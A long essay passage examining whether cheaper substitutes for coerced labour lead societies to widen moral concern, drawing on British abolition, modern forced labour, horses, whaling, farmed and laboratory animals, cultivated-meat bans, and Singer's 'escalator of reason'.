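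Abolition also cost Britain money in other ways. The navy spent decades chasing slave ships, and sugar became more expensive. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) put the total cost at nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Abolitionists had argued that free workers would produce more than slaves, but planters disagreed. Brown thinks the planters were largely right. In Jamaica, sugar production roughly halved after emancipation because many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. Domar would have predicted this for an island with spare land, but it poses a problem for Pleasants's thesis about wage labour as a workable alternative.

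For Britain as a whole, slavery still had an advantage over the best alternative in 1833 (*b* in the earlier formula was positive), so the British must have given the slaves some weight or had another reason for abolishing it. But the advantage was unevenly spread. A planter stood to lose most of his fortune, while a weaver in Nottingham who signed a petition would only pay a little more for sugar. Brown calls this kind of opposition "costless". Hundreds of thousands of people signed, most of whom had never met a slave or a slave-owner.

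The weaver's position gives some support to the enabling version of the claim, but he could oppose slavery and sacrifice little because the slaves were across the Atlantic. No machine had taken over cane cutting, and Caribbean planters still used slaves to do it.

### The Quakers and the American Revolution

If neither machines nor falling profits ended British slavery, the campaigners matter more, and so does why they appeared when they did. People had disapproved of slavery for a very long time, but a campaign to end it everywhere was new in the 1780s.

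Brown traces the campaign to the Quakers, a small Protestant group without a priesthood. Any member could speak with religious authority, so the majority could not easily silence the few who objected to slavery. These few argued that slavery needed violence and produced wealth and pride, all of which Quakers were supposed to avoid. At first they were trying to reform other Quakers. By the 1770s a Quaker in Pennsylvania who refused to give up his slaves could lose his membership.

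Quakers in Barbados heard the same arguments and never became important abolitionists. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown explains that slaves were usually 5% to 10% of the population in the northern colonies and did much the same work as poor white people, while the whole economy of Barbados depended on them. This comparison is one of the better pieces of evidence for premise 3, because Quakers condemned slavery where they could manage without it and mostly put up with it where they could not. But it covers only two places, and the authorities in Barbados had more reason to silence critics.

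The American Revolution brought the issue to a much wider public. Colonists who objected to British taxes began talking about natural rights, and the Quaker writer Anthony Benezet asked why slaves did not have them too. British writers mocked the rebels as slave-owners who preached liberty, and the rebels answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither group meant to free anyone, Brown says, but both were now treating slavery as somebody's fault and not just as a normal part of life. Once it was shameful to defend slavery, people could look virtuous by opposing it.

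After Britain lost the war, a few people used this opening. Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and eager to make a name for himself, helped to found a national campaign against the slave trade in 1787. The campaigners also needed luck. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, and several members of the next government already opposed the trade. In 1832 a reform of Parliament, passed for other reasons, weakened the planters' allies. The campaign had been active for most of fifty years and was able to take advantage of both events.

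After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain used its diplomats and warships to press other countries to stop trading in slaves. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. He thinks that without Britain, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, despite industrialisation and mechanisation.

His claim about other countries is too strong. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania began a gradual abolition in 1780, before Clarkson's campaign began. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, slaves rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom while British troops were fighting to keep slavery there. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have abolished slavery even without the Revolution. The claim fits the later abolitions in Africa, Asia and Latin America much better, though Britain's part in them varied a good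 deal.

### Whether machines would have ended slavery later

Someone who accepts all this could still say that the campaigners only made abolition come sooner. As machines took over heavy labour, owners would have wanted fewer slaves, and the work left would have been skilled and hard to force people to do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give some support to the point about skilled work. In their model, a coerced worker has a reason to avoid learning skills that make her more useful to her master, because he will only drive her harder. She may even want to sabotage his equipment. So force should work better for digging and hauling than for work that takes training and care.

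When 80,000 Hours put the argument to Brown, he replied that owners have wanted slaves for much more than heavy labour. In his view, the typical slave in human history was a girl or a child, not a strong man, and sexual exploitation was a large part of slavery. Rulers took boys of seven or eight and raised them as soldiers. Rich families kept slaves for show. Slaves also did skilled work, including running much of the Roman Empire's administration.

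These uses are a serious problem for premise 2, because a tractor cannot replace a person whose owner wants someone to command. Even so, slavery might not have survived on the same scale. Cotton, sugar and coffee were the main reasons for shipping millions of Africans to the Americas, and machines eventually took over a good deal of that work. Without the plantations, slavery might have shrunk to households, armies and brothels, where it would have been legal and fairly common.

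Brown's estimate looks modest, because slavery lasted well into the twentieth century in a few places and industrial states returned to something close to it, forced labour, when it suited them. Saudi Arabia did not abolish slavery until 1962, when rich families there already had cars and refrigerators, and Mauritania did not until 1981. By the autumn of 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion, in some of the most modern factories in the world. The Soviet Union used prisoners to build canals and mine gold.

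### MacAskill's use of the history, and his critics

The philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about how people today can improve the very long-term future. He reasons that if a few activists could help to end something as old and profitable as slavery, people who want moral change have to bring it about rather than wait for it. His hero is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and spent decades shaming slave-owners with theatrical protests. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses an unusual moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists within what he calls a "moment of plasticity".

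Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill presents abolition as the work of moral pioneers and hardly mentions the people who ended slavery by force. MacAskill gives Lay several pages but never names Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution. He also says little about the buying out of slave owners. MacAskill's defence is that he was looking for what was surprising about abolition. Slaves had always resisted slavery, for obvious reasons, but large numbers of people who benefited from it had never attacked it before.

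That is a reasonable way to choose a topic, but it can mislead readers about what caused abolition. The British Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people. The American Civil War and the constitutional amendment that followed freed nearly four million, after the slave states had tried to leave the Union to protect slavery. Even in the British case, a large slave revolt in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 frightened Parliament shortly before it acted. Where revolt or war ended slavery, it did so largely by making slavery too dangerous or too expensive to keep, which the model represents as a higher *k*.

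However, the revolts do not show that abolition was bound to happen. There had been many slave revolts before Haiti's, but none had permanently ended slavery in a whole country. Lincoln's election in 1860 depended on a Northern antislavery movement that had grown out of the earlier campaigns. Force and persuasion worked together in both Britain and the United States, and it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

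Scholars who stress economic change have a better argument than falling profits. The historian Thomas Haskell suggested in 1985 that long-distance trade trained people to keep promises and to think about the remote effects of their actions. A merchant used to arranging events across an ocean may find it harder to think that slavery there has nothing to do with him. If Haskell is right, a trading and industrialising society would tend to produce abolitionists even while slavery was making it rich. But the Dutch, who were at least as good at long-distance trade as the British, had no comparable mass movement and abolished slavery in their Caribbean colonies only in 1863.

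The end of serfdom may be the best evidence that abolition was likely even without campaigners. The Habsburg emperor formally abolished serfdom in Bohemia in 1781, six years before the British campaign began, though villagers still owed forced labour until the revolutions of 1848. Russia freed more than twenty million serfs in 1861, after defeat in war had convinced the tsar that his country was backward. Neither country had a mass movement like Britain's. Several different societies gave up forms of forced labour within about eighty years of each other, which would be an odd coincidence if each had depended on a campaigner like Benjamin Lay. But their rulers read the same books and watched each other closely, so the reforms may not have been independent.

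People sometimes make Brown's position sound more extreme than it is. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given how the world looked in the eighteenth. In his other interview, he said that abolition was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. These statements do not fit together well. The most consistent reading is that he thinks a movement was unlikely to start, but that once one had started, success became far more likely. He also suspects that Britain might still have had some kind of antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child.

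According to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. This counts against the strict version of the claim, but the tendency version could still be true.

### Why a single wave of abolition is hard to learn from

Every country in the world has abolished slavery, but most acted under pressure from countries that had already abolished it, or copied them. Because most of these abolitions were not independent, they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than their number suggests.

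This difference strongly affects how much anyone can conclude. Suppose that a world like that of 1750 has a 90% chance of ending legal slavery within 250 years under one theory, and a 30% chance under a rival theory. Someone who starts out undecided and learns that it happened once should favour the first theory by 3 to 1. If it had happened in each of ten separate worlds, the odds would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. With only one wave, the evidence still favours the view that abolition was likely, but someone with a good reason to doubt that view can still doubt it.

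The partly independent cases add a little evidence. Haiti and Russia can arguably be counted separately. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in the year 9 but dropped the ban about three years later. Slavery died out in England in the century or so after the Norman Conquest, without any campaign that historians know of, though serfdom remained. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. These cases suggest that abolition could happen in more than one way and could be reversed.

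None of the ancient and medieval societies tests the claim about tools, because they had almost no machines. Industry and the campaign against slavery both began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and then spread together, often on the same ships. Nobody has seen an industrial society develop without contact with abolitionists, or a worldwide campaign against slavery develop without industry. Brown told 80,000 Hours that historians have not settled how the two were connected. It seems unlikely that machines led to the campaign by replacing slaves, since it began when steam engines were still rare and had done almost nothing to make slaves unnecessary. A connection through trade, cheap printing or the growth of the middle class is more plausible.

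### Forced labour today

Slavery is now illegal everywhere, but it has not disappeared. Walk Free's *Global findings* estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. According to Global Issues' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), about 28 million of them were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The total had risen since 2016, though some of the rise may reflect better counting, since victims are hidden and researchers have to estimate their number from surveys.

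Far more people were in forced labour worldwide in 2021 than were enslaved in the United States in 1860, when there were 3.95 million slaves. But they made up only about 0.35% of the world's population, while an estimated 95% of people were in some kind of bondage in the eighteenth century. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the older figure includes serfs with much more freedom than plantation slaves.

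The law has probably done more than machines to keep the share so low, because it deters employers from using force even where the work is still done by hand. Where the law is weak, cheap tools have not been enough to end forced labour. An earlier International Labour Organization estimate, cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, put about two thirds of forced workers in private businesses and households, in jobs such as farming, mining and domestic service. Machines exist for much of this work, but they have to compete with workers who are hardly paid.

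World Economic Forum (2022) reports that migrant workers are more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labour. This fits the model well. A migrant has very little to escape to if her employer has taken her passport and she owes money to the agent who found her the job. Her employer can easily threaten her, and a better machine would help her only if she had somewhere else to go.

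## Draught animals, whales and farmed animals after a substitute appeared

Slavery ended mostly in a single wave, so it offers little to compare. Animals provide several cases that are more independent of one another. For each, we can ask what the substitute was, whether people then used the animals less, whether law or opinion changed, and which change came first. The order matters for premise 3 because, if people come to condemn what they no longer need, the substitute should come first, then the fall in use, then the condemnation.

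| Animals | Substitute | Use of the animals | Law or opinion | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules | Tractors and cars | Fell by 87% on US farms from 1920 to 1958 | Laws against cruelty, and later limits on slaughter | Cruelty laws, by decades |
| Whales | Petroleum, later vegetable oils | Rose enormously, then nearly ended | Moratorium from 1986 | Petroleum, then the near-exhaustion of whales, then the moratorium |
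| Farmed animals | Plant-based and cultivated meat | Still rising | Limits on cages, and bans on one substitute | Limits on cages, since no substitute is yet cheap and popular |
| Laboratory animals | Cell cultures and computer models | Falling in Britain | Plans in 2025 to phase out many tests | Concern, by more than a century |

### Horses

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, when few farmers owned a tractor, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The number rose to almost 26 million in 1920 and fell to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, explains that a farmer gets more done in a day with a tractor, and that in one study from the South tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that farm draught animals ate the output of about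 22% of the cropland harvested in the United States between 1880 and 1920. Farmers who got rid of their horses could use that land for other crops, including feed for the cattle and chickens they raised for meat.

Mules lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, where labour was cheap and a tractor cost too much for so few acres. By 1956, about two thirds of the American farms that still worked horses or mules used them fewer than ten days a year.

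Many of the animals ended up as pet food. Between 1948 and 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 2.7 million horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Csorba puts this at about 40% of the animals that disappeared from farms. The true share was probably lower, because Csorba measures disappearances by the yearly fall in the total, which misses animals that were replaced by newborn foals. But the slaughter figures leave out plants that the federal government did not inspect, which would raise the share. Either way, many real farmers acted like the one who sends his oxen to the butcher when the tractor arrives.

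Concern for horses was much older than the tractor. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to cruelly beat or ill-treat horses and cattle. New York strengthened its law in 1866 at the urging of Henry Bergh, who founded America's first animal protection society. Karl Benz did not patent his motor car until 1886. Railways had meanwhile made city horses more necessary, because horses hauled the freight from the station. So lawmakers protected horses from cruelty when they depended on them heavily, which is not the order premise 3 predicts. But these laws only forbade mistreatment, and an owner could still work a horse all day.

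A further change came after horses had lost most of their work. Californians voted in 1998 to ban the slaughter of horses for human food, and the last horse slaughterhouses in the United States closed in 2007. Americans still keep between six and seven million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company. Oxen lost their work too, yet no state has banned the slaughter of cattle. The difference may be that Americans no longer needed horses but still wanted beef. This supports premise 3 and fits the experiments in which people who expected to eat an animal credited it with less of a mind. However, Americans gave up very little to protect horses. Hardly any Americans ate horse meat in 1998, and after 2007 dealers went on sending tens of thousands of horses a year to slaughterhouses in Mexico and Canada.

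### Whales

In the early nineteenth century, many people lit their homes with whale oil. After Americans began drilling for petroleum in 1859, cheap kerosene took over most of that market, and American whaling shrank. In 1870 this might have looked like a perfect example of West's argument, since lower cost was leading people to replace a product made by killing whales with one that hurt no animals.

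According to *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997), Norwegian whalers then turned to blue, fin and sei whales, which had been too fast and strong to hunt from rowing boats. One blue whale with several harpoons in it towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours before it broke the lines and escaped. In 1868 Svend Foyn successfully hunted these whales from a small steamship with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon, and he used a steam winch to keep the carcasses from sinking. The market for whale oil was weak, but Foyn's methods cut the cost of getting the oil enough for the Norwegians to prosper.

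Early in the twentieth century, chemists created a new market for whale oil by using hydrogenation to turn it into a solid fat with no fishy taste, which manufacturers put in soap and margarine. From 1925, factory ships hauled whole whales up a ramp in the stern and processed them at sea, where British officials could no longer control the ships. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931. Later hunting boats ran on diesel, so petroleum, which had replaced whale oil in lamps, now fuelled whaling.

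Robert Rocha and two colleagues estimate that whalers killed 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999. American whalers killed over 350,000 in the nineteenth century. In Scientific American's *World's Whaling Slaughter Tallied at 3 Million*, Rocha calls 2.9 million a lower bound because it leaves out whales that escaped with fatal wounds. Clapham writes in *New paper on global whaling totals* that the total includes 178,811 whales that the Soviet Union killed without reporting them.

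The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, did little at first to slow the killing. It set a single Antarctic quota for several species, counting one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers therefore hunted the valuable blue whales until they were scarce, then fin whales, and then sei whales. The world catch peaked in the early 1960s and fell as whales became harder to find. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. By the time of the vote, whalers had made 99.1% of the century's kills, according to a passage quoted in Mic's *New Report Shows Humans Killed Nearly 3 Million Whales*.

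People used whales less before they banned whaling, which on the surface fits premise 3. Vegetable oils had made whale oil easier to do without, but much of the decline happened because whalers were running out of whales. At least 24 of the 25 countries that voted for the ban also had no whaling industry to lose. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* gives the result as 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Eight countries still had whaling industries, and all of them except Spain voted against.

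Many supporters of the ban probably cared about whales as well. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group, attributes the vote both to falling demand and to growing awareness that whales are intelligent and suffer when hunted. Recordings of humpback songs had sold well in the 1970s, and "Save the Whales" had become a popular slogan.

Norway, Japan and Iceland are rich countries with modern machines, yet they still choose to hunt whales. Iceland's government will submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling in the country. Icelandic whalers had killed 80 fin whales in the 2026 season by 9 September, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

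Fishing gear now kills far more whales and dolphins than harpoons do. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) gives the International Whaling Commission's estimate of more than 300,000 a year, though most are small dolphins and porpoises. Fishermen do not want to catch them, but safer gear costs money and takes effort to use. Many countries evidently care enough about whales to stop hunting them, which costs little, but not enough to make their fishing fleets adopt safer gear.

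### Farmed animals

Long before anyone offered a good substitute for meat, farmers got new tools that made animals cheaper to use, including vitamin D and antibiotics, which West mentioned. Chickens without sunlight cannot make enough vitamin D and develop soft bones, so farmers used to let them outdoors. In the 1920s farmers learned to add cod-liver oil to the feed instead. In 1923 Celia Steele of Delaware ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She raised them in a shed to sell as meat, and made enough profit that within three years she had built a barn for 10,000.

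Crowded birds also catch diseases from each other. From about 1950 farmers mixed antibiotics into the feed, which also made the birds grow faster. Around 1970 they got a vaccine against Marek's disease, a viral illness that causes tumours and spreads quickly through large flocks. These inventions let farmers keep chickens in worse conditions before reaching the limit Grilo described, at which deaths cost a farmer more than he saves. Breeders also increased the output of each bird. In 1925 an American meat chicken took about sixteen weeks to reach 2.5 pounds. Today it takes less than seven weeks to reach more than six pounds, and sometimes its legs can hardly support it.

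People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about nine tenths of them chickens, according to statistics from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Fish are harder to count because governments record their weight, not their number. The researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. With two colleagues, they estimated that fish farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019, roughly nine times as many as in 1990.

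People generally eat more meat as they get richer. The supply of meat, measured before shops and households throw any away, is roughly 90 kilograms per person a year in high-income countries and about 10 in the poorest. In China it rose from about 4 kilograms in 1961 to more than 60 today. India is a large exception, with only about 5 kilograms, partly because of its vegetarian traditions.

Meat consumption may start to fall once a country is rich enough. In Germany it fell from about 61 kilograms per person in 2018 to about 52 in 2023, on a narrower measure that counts only what people eat. But the weight of meat eaten can fall while the number of animals killed rises. It takes well over a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one steer, so someone who replaces beef with chicken to help the climate increases the number of animals killed.

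Lawmakers and voters have sometimes improved conditions for farmed animals without waiting for a substitute. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens took effect in 2012. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a law against selling eggs from caged hens, even though it would make eggs more expensive. This is evidence of concern for an animal that people still use. However, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive farming in 2022, and the main US law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens.

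### Plant-based and cultivated meat

Plant-based meat imitates meat with ingredients such as soya and peas. Cultivated meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a tank. Early producers fed the cells serum from the blood of unborn calves, and companies have since been trying to replace the serum. Without it, cultivated meat would be close to a tool that cannot suffer, provided taking the first cells did not hurt the animal.

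Neither product has replaced many animals so far. In 2023 plant-based meat cost about 75% more per pound than animal meat in American shops, and the shops sold about a quarter fewer packs of it than in 2021. Starbucks has since dropped its sandwich made with Impossible's plant-based meat, according to Protein Report's *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food* (2026).

Cultivated meat is much harder to find. The first cultivated burger, which a Dutch team served in 2013, cost about €250,000 to make. Singapore allowed sales in 2020, the United States in 2023, and Australia and New Zealand in 2025. In 2024 a Singapore butcher began selling a chicken product for 60 Singapore dollars a kilogram. Only 3% of it was cultivated chicken, and the rest was mostly plants.

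In the 1950s, American dogs ate meat from horses that tractors had replaced. Ivy Farm won approval in Britain in the autumn of 2026 to sell cultivated Wagyu beef as pet food, so dogs there may soon eat beef produced without slaughtering a cow.

### Bans on cultivated meat

Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024. Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to News From The States' *Texas becomes seventh state to ban lab-grown meat*. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* reports that in 2026 South Dakota passed a temporary ban on sales and Mississippi became the first state to ban cultivated dairy. About a fifth of Americans live in these eight states. Italy passed a ban in 2023, when no company had permission to sell cultivated meat for human food in the European Union. Hungary's government proposed a similar law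 in 2024.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was protecting people from a "global elite" that wanted to make them eat "meat grown in a petri dish or bugs", according to Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*. Italian ministers spoke about food traditions, farmers and health. Indiana's legislators said their two-year ban would allow more time for research. Someone could support a ban for any of these reasons without thinking that animals should suffer. West worried in 2017 that something like this might happen.

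The bans are a problem for premise 2 because a tool cannot take over a job if the law forbids its use. Lawmakers passed these bans while cultivated meat was still too rare and expensive to threaten many farmers. A defender of the larger claim could exclude societies that ban the tool, but the claim would then apply only to societies that have such tools and are willing to use them, and there may be fewer of those.

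Another reply is that the bans reflect the interests of meat producers, not the values of the public. This fits Texas quite well. The state produces almost 15% of American beef, and its beef industry supported the ban. Two cultivated-meat companies challenging the law told a federal appeals court that it shields Texan cattle producers from out-of-state competitors. A scientist quoted by The Texas Tribune (2025) called the ban "pure politics". Butter producers had similar success in getting margarine restricted, and those restrictions had little to do with how people felt about cows. In the 1930s many European governments discouraged people from making and eating margarine, partly to protect butter producers, and Wisconsin banned yellow margarine from 1895 until 1967.

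Meat producers disagreed about the bans on cultivated meat. A representative of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association told Fortune (2024) that it opposed outright bans and was "not afraid of competing" with cultivated meat. The Meat Institute, which represents large meat companies, warned Alabama's lawmakers that their ban was probably unconstitutional. One of its members, JBS, was developing cultivated meat. The bans also don't closely match where the cattle industry is large. Kansas has more cattle than most states and no ban, and a bill in Oklahoma passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Republicans governed all eight states that passed bans, so party loyalties probably mattered too.

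Even if producers' interests explain every ban, the claim, as a general forecast, still has to allow for their resistance, because almost every society that uses animals has people who earn a living from them. Mississippi's legislators passed their ban unanimously, which suggests they did not expect many voters to object on behalf of animals. But few voters had ever tasted cultivated meat, and people may defend a product more strongly once they are used to buying it.

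A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban in autumn 2026, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Texas's two-year ban took effect in September 2025, so lawmakers must soon decide whether to renew it. If cultivated meat became cheap and popular and the bans remained, they would be much stronger evidence against the argument than they are now.

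### Laboratory animals

Laboratories stopped using animals for pregnancy tests because a substitute was more convenient. Until the 1960s, a doctor who wanted to confirm a pregnancy might send a urine sample to a laboratory, where a technician injected it into a rabbit or a frog. Laboratories then switched to antibody test kits, which were quicker and cheaper. Concern for animals can also come before a substitute. The European Union completed its ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals in 2013, although scientists still had no full replacement for some of the tests.

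In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for monoclonal antibodies (a class of drugs based on proteins of the immune system) and some other drugs. Companies could instead use computer models or human cells grown in a laboratory. Congress had already confirmed in a December 2022 law that companies may use such methods, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. In December 2025 the agency proposed reducing safety tests on monkeys for some antibodies, and in March 2026 it issued draft guidance on the standards that new methods must meet. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that the experts still expect it to be difficult to use the methods more widely and to get countries to agree on them.

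In its account of the first year, the FDA (2026) emphasises accuracy and cost. It says more than 90% of the drugs that pass animal tests do not win approval, often because trials in people reveal problems with safety or effectiveness. This suggests that animal tests predict human reactions poorly, but it does not show how many dangerous drugs the tests kept away from people. In its original announcement, the FDA also mentioned animal welfare, saying the new methods could eventually spare thousands of animals a year, including dogs and primates.

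Britain has regulated animal experiments since 1876. In November 2025 the UK government published its *Replacing animals in science strategy*, a plan to phase them out "in all but exceptional circumstances". Ministers aimed to replace animals in some major safety tests by the end of 2025 and to cut the use of dogs and primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. The RSPCA (2025), Britain's largest animal welfare charity, cautiously welcomed the plan. Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn*. Keir Starmer's government, which set the targets, ended in 2026, so other ministers will have to meet them.

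British scientists carried out 2.64 million procedures on animals in 2024, down from about 4.1 million in 2015. POST, which advises Parliament on science, says 22% of the 2024 procedures were for regulators and about half were for discovery research. Regulatory tests are probably easier to replace, because a regulator wants the answer to a fixed question, such as whether a drug damages the liver. A researcher studying how a disease develops may not know in advance which parts of the body matter, so may need a whole animal.

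Accuracy, cost and concern for animals all favour the new methods, so we cannot tell from these plans how much weight anyone gives to the animals. But Britain's choice of species is some evidence of concern, because ministers set a separate target for dogs and primates even though they account for well under 1% of British procedures. Monkeys are very expensive, which may partly explain their inclusion, but cost is a less likely reason for singling out dogs.

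Horseshoe crabs may gain much more from the American plan than dogs or monkeys will. Companies bleed them to make a test for bacterial toxins in injectable drugs, even though a synthetic alternative has been on sale since 2003. The FDA says its updated guidance on this test could spare more than a million animals a year. Some of the strongest campaigners for the change were bird conservationists, who wanted more crabs to survive because migrating shorebirds eat their eggs.

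## Whether wealth, reasoning or competition widens moral concern in every society

People stopped using most horses and nearly stopped hunting whales, but the tools that replaced these animals did little to make anyone care about them. So if concern is to spread to all sentient beings and last, as premise 4 claims, something else must cause it, even in societies that never had a reformer like Thomas Clarkson or Henry Bergh. Philosophers and historians have suggested reasoning, wealth, trade and competition. These explain fairly well why human strangers start treating each other better, but they explain concern for animals less well, because an ox cannot argue, sign a contract or join an army.

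### Singer's escalator of reason

Singer thinks reasoning widens people's concern even when they don't intend it to. Someone who lives in a group has to defend his conduct to the others, and "it was good for me" won't persuade them. He has to offer reasons they could accept, so he starts to treat his own interests as one set among many. He then has trouble explaining why "it was good for my country" should be a better reason than "it was good for me". Singer compares this to stepping onto an escalator to go a few metres and finding it hard to get off before the end. He expects the moral standards of rational, social beings to tend towards impartiality even in a remote galaxy, though he says the forces opposing this tendency might be much stronger or weaker there.

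One of Singer's examples is inheritance law. States in much of Europe used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. France's revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 because it went against human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code then limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave French people the same rights, and in 1819 France dropped that condition. Singer sees this as a case of reasoning leading people beyond reciprocity. But supporters of the 1819 law argued largely that it would bring foreign money into France, so self-interest may explain it just as well.

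His other example comes from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied race in America before the civil rights movement. Myrdal thought that public discussion was forcing white Americans to notice the conflict between their general principles, which referred to all human beings, and the way they treated black people. This is better evidence for the escalator, but black Americans could join the discussion and point out the conflict themselves, which animals cannot do.

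Singer therefore needs a different argument for extending moral concern to animals. He suggests that an impartial person imagines living the lives of everyone his action affects. The farmer can imagine feeling the ox's sore neck, but he finds nothing to feel when he imagines being a tree. This works if he tries it, but no one he has to answer to will require him to.

### Stopping at a convenient boundary

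The usual objection to Singer is that people can limit their moral concern at any boundary without contradicting themselves. Singer quotes a biblical law that let the Israelites keep foreigners as slaves but not each other, and says that nobody could have recommended it to the Canaanites. But a Canaanite slave-owner might have accepted the rule "every people may enslave foreigners", which does not favour any particular people. "Every species should put itself first" likewise favours no particular species, and other animals cannot object to it.

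Singer discusses a similar principle, that everyone should pursue their own interests whatever the consequences. He admits that it is consistent but asks why anyone should accept it. He argues that if people merely prefer it, their preference should count for no more than anyone else's, and if they say it is true regardless of what anyone wants, they must explain how such a truth could exist. This is a good challenge, but weighing all preferences equally already assumes impartiality, so it won't persuade someone who hasn't accepted it.

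Benjamin Franklin's story about eating fish shows how people stop following reasoning that would widen their moral concern. As a young man he thought that killing fish was a kind of murder. Then he smelled cod frying on a ship, remembered that he had seen smaller fish inside the cod, and decided that if fish ate each other, he could eat them. He joked that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for anything one wants to do.

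Still, arguments change what some people eat. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer published an experiment on 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. They randomly assigned half the students to study the ethics of eating factory-farmed meat and the rest to study charitable giving. Afterwards 43% of the meat group agreed that eating such meat is wrong, compared with 29% of the charity group. In receipts from campus dining halls and cafés, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Reasoning can therefore extend moral concern to beings that cannot argue for themselves.

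But most of the meat group did not accept the conclusion, and even much longer exposure to such arguments may not change habits much. In an earlier survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethics professors thought it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers.

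There is some evidence that reasoning leads people in different societies towards wider moral concern. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi, who knew nothing of the Greeks, argued that people should care about other families and other states as they do about their own. His followers were an influential movement for a couple of centuries, but it had disappeared by the early years of the Han dynasty. Later Chinese thinkers mostly thought it unnatural to care about strangers as much as one's parents. So reasoning may widen moral concern in many societies, but a society can also reject that wider concern and not return to it for two thousand years.

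### Safety, threat and the size of the circle

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think people's circumstances affect how widely they extend moral concern more than their arguments do. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they note that evolution explains quite easily why people help relatives and those who might help them back, but not why some care about foreigners who can do nothing for them, let alone hens. They conclude that human nature is flexible, though some other writers conclude that it will always keep concern narrow. Some water fleas grow defensive spines only when they detect chemicals from a predator. Similarly, people become suspicious of outsiders when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack, and can adopt a more inclusive morality when they feel safe.

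Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that this concedes too much to the pessimists. If people include outsiders only while life is comfortable, inclusion fails in harsh conditions, when it matters most. He prefers institutions that work regardless of how people feel. A court can protect a foreigner during a famine even if the judge has stopped sympathising with foreigners.

Sauer's objection is serious for premise 4, which requires moral concern to survive hardship such as a tripling of fuel prices. His remedy might work for animals, since an inspector can enforce a law on cages without caring about hens. But people would still have to want the law, even when food is short. Citizens often defend courts because they may need one themselves, but they would not have that reason to defend a law protecting hens.

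Fear can also return to a rich country. Denmark is among the richest and most trusting societies in the world. In November 2020 its government ordered farmers to kill all of their mink, roughly 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the coronavirus had spread among them. The agriculture minister resigned over the order, but only because the government had no legal power to give it for healthy herds. (The farmers would have killed most of the mink for their fur within weeks anyway, which says something about how wide the circle was before the threat.)

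People can also fear dangers that aren't real. In 1994, Rwandan broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and told listeners that Tutsis were planning to kill them. Any group that gains from narrow loyalties has a reason to spread fear like this, so wealth alone won't guarantee that people feel safe.

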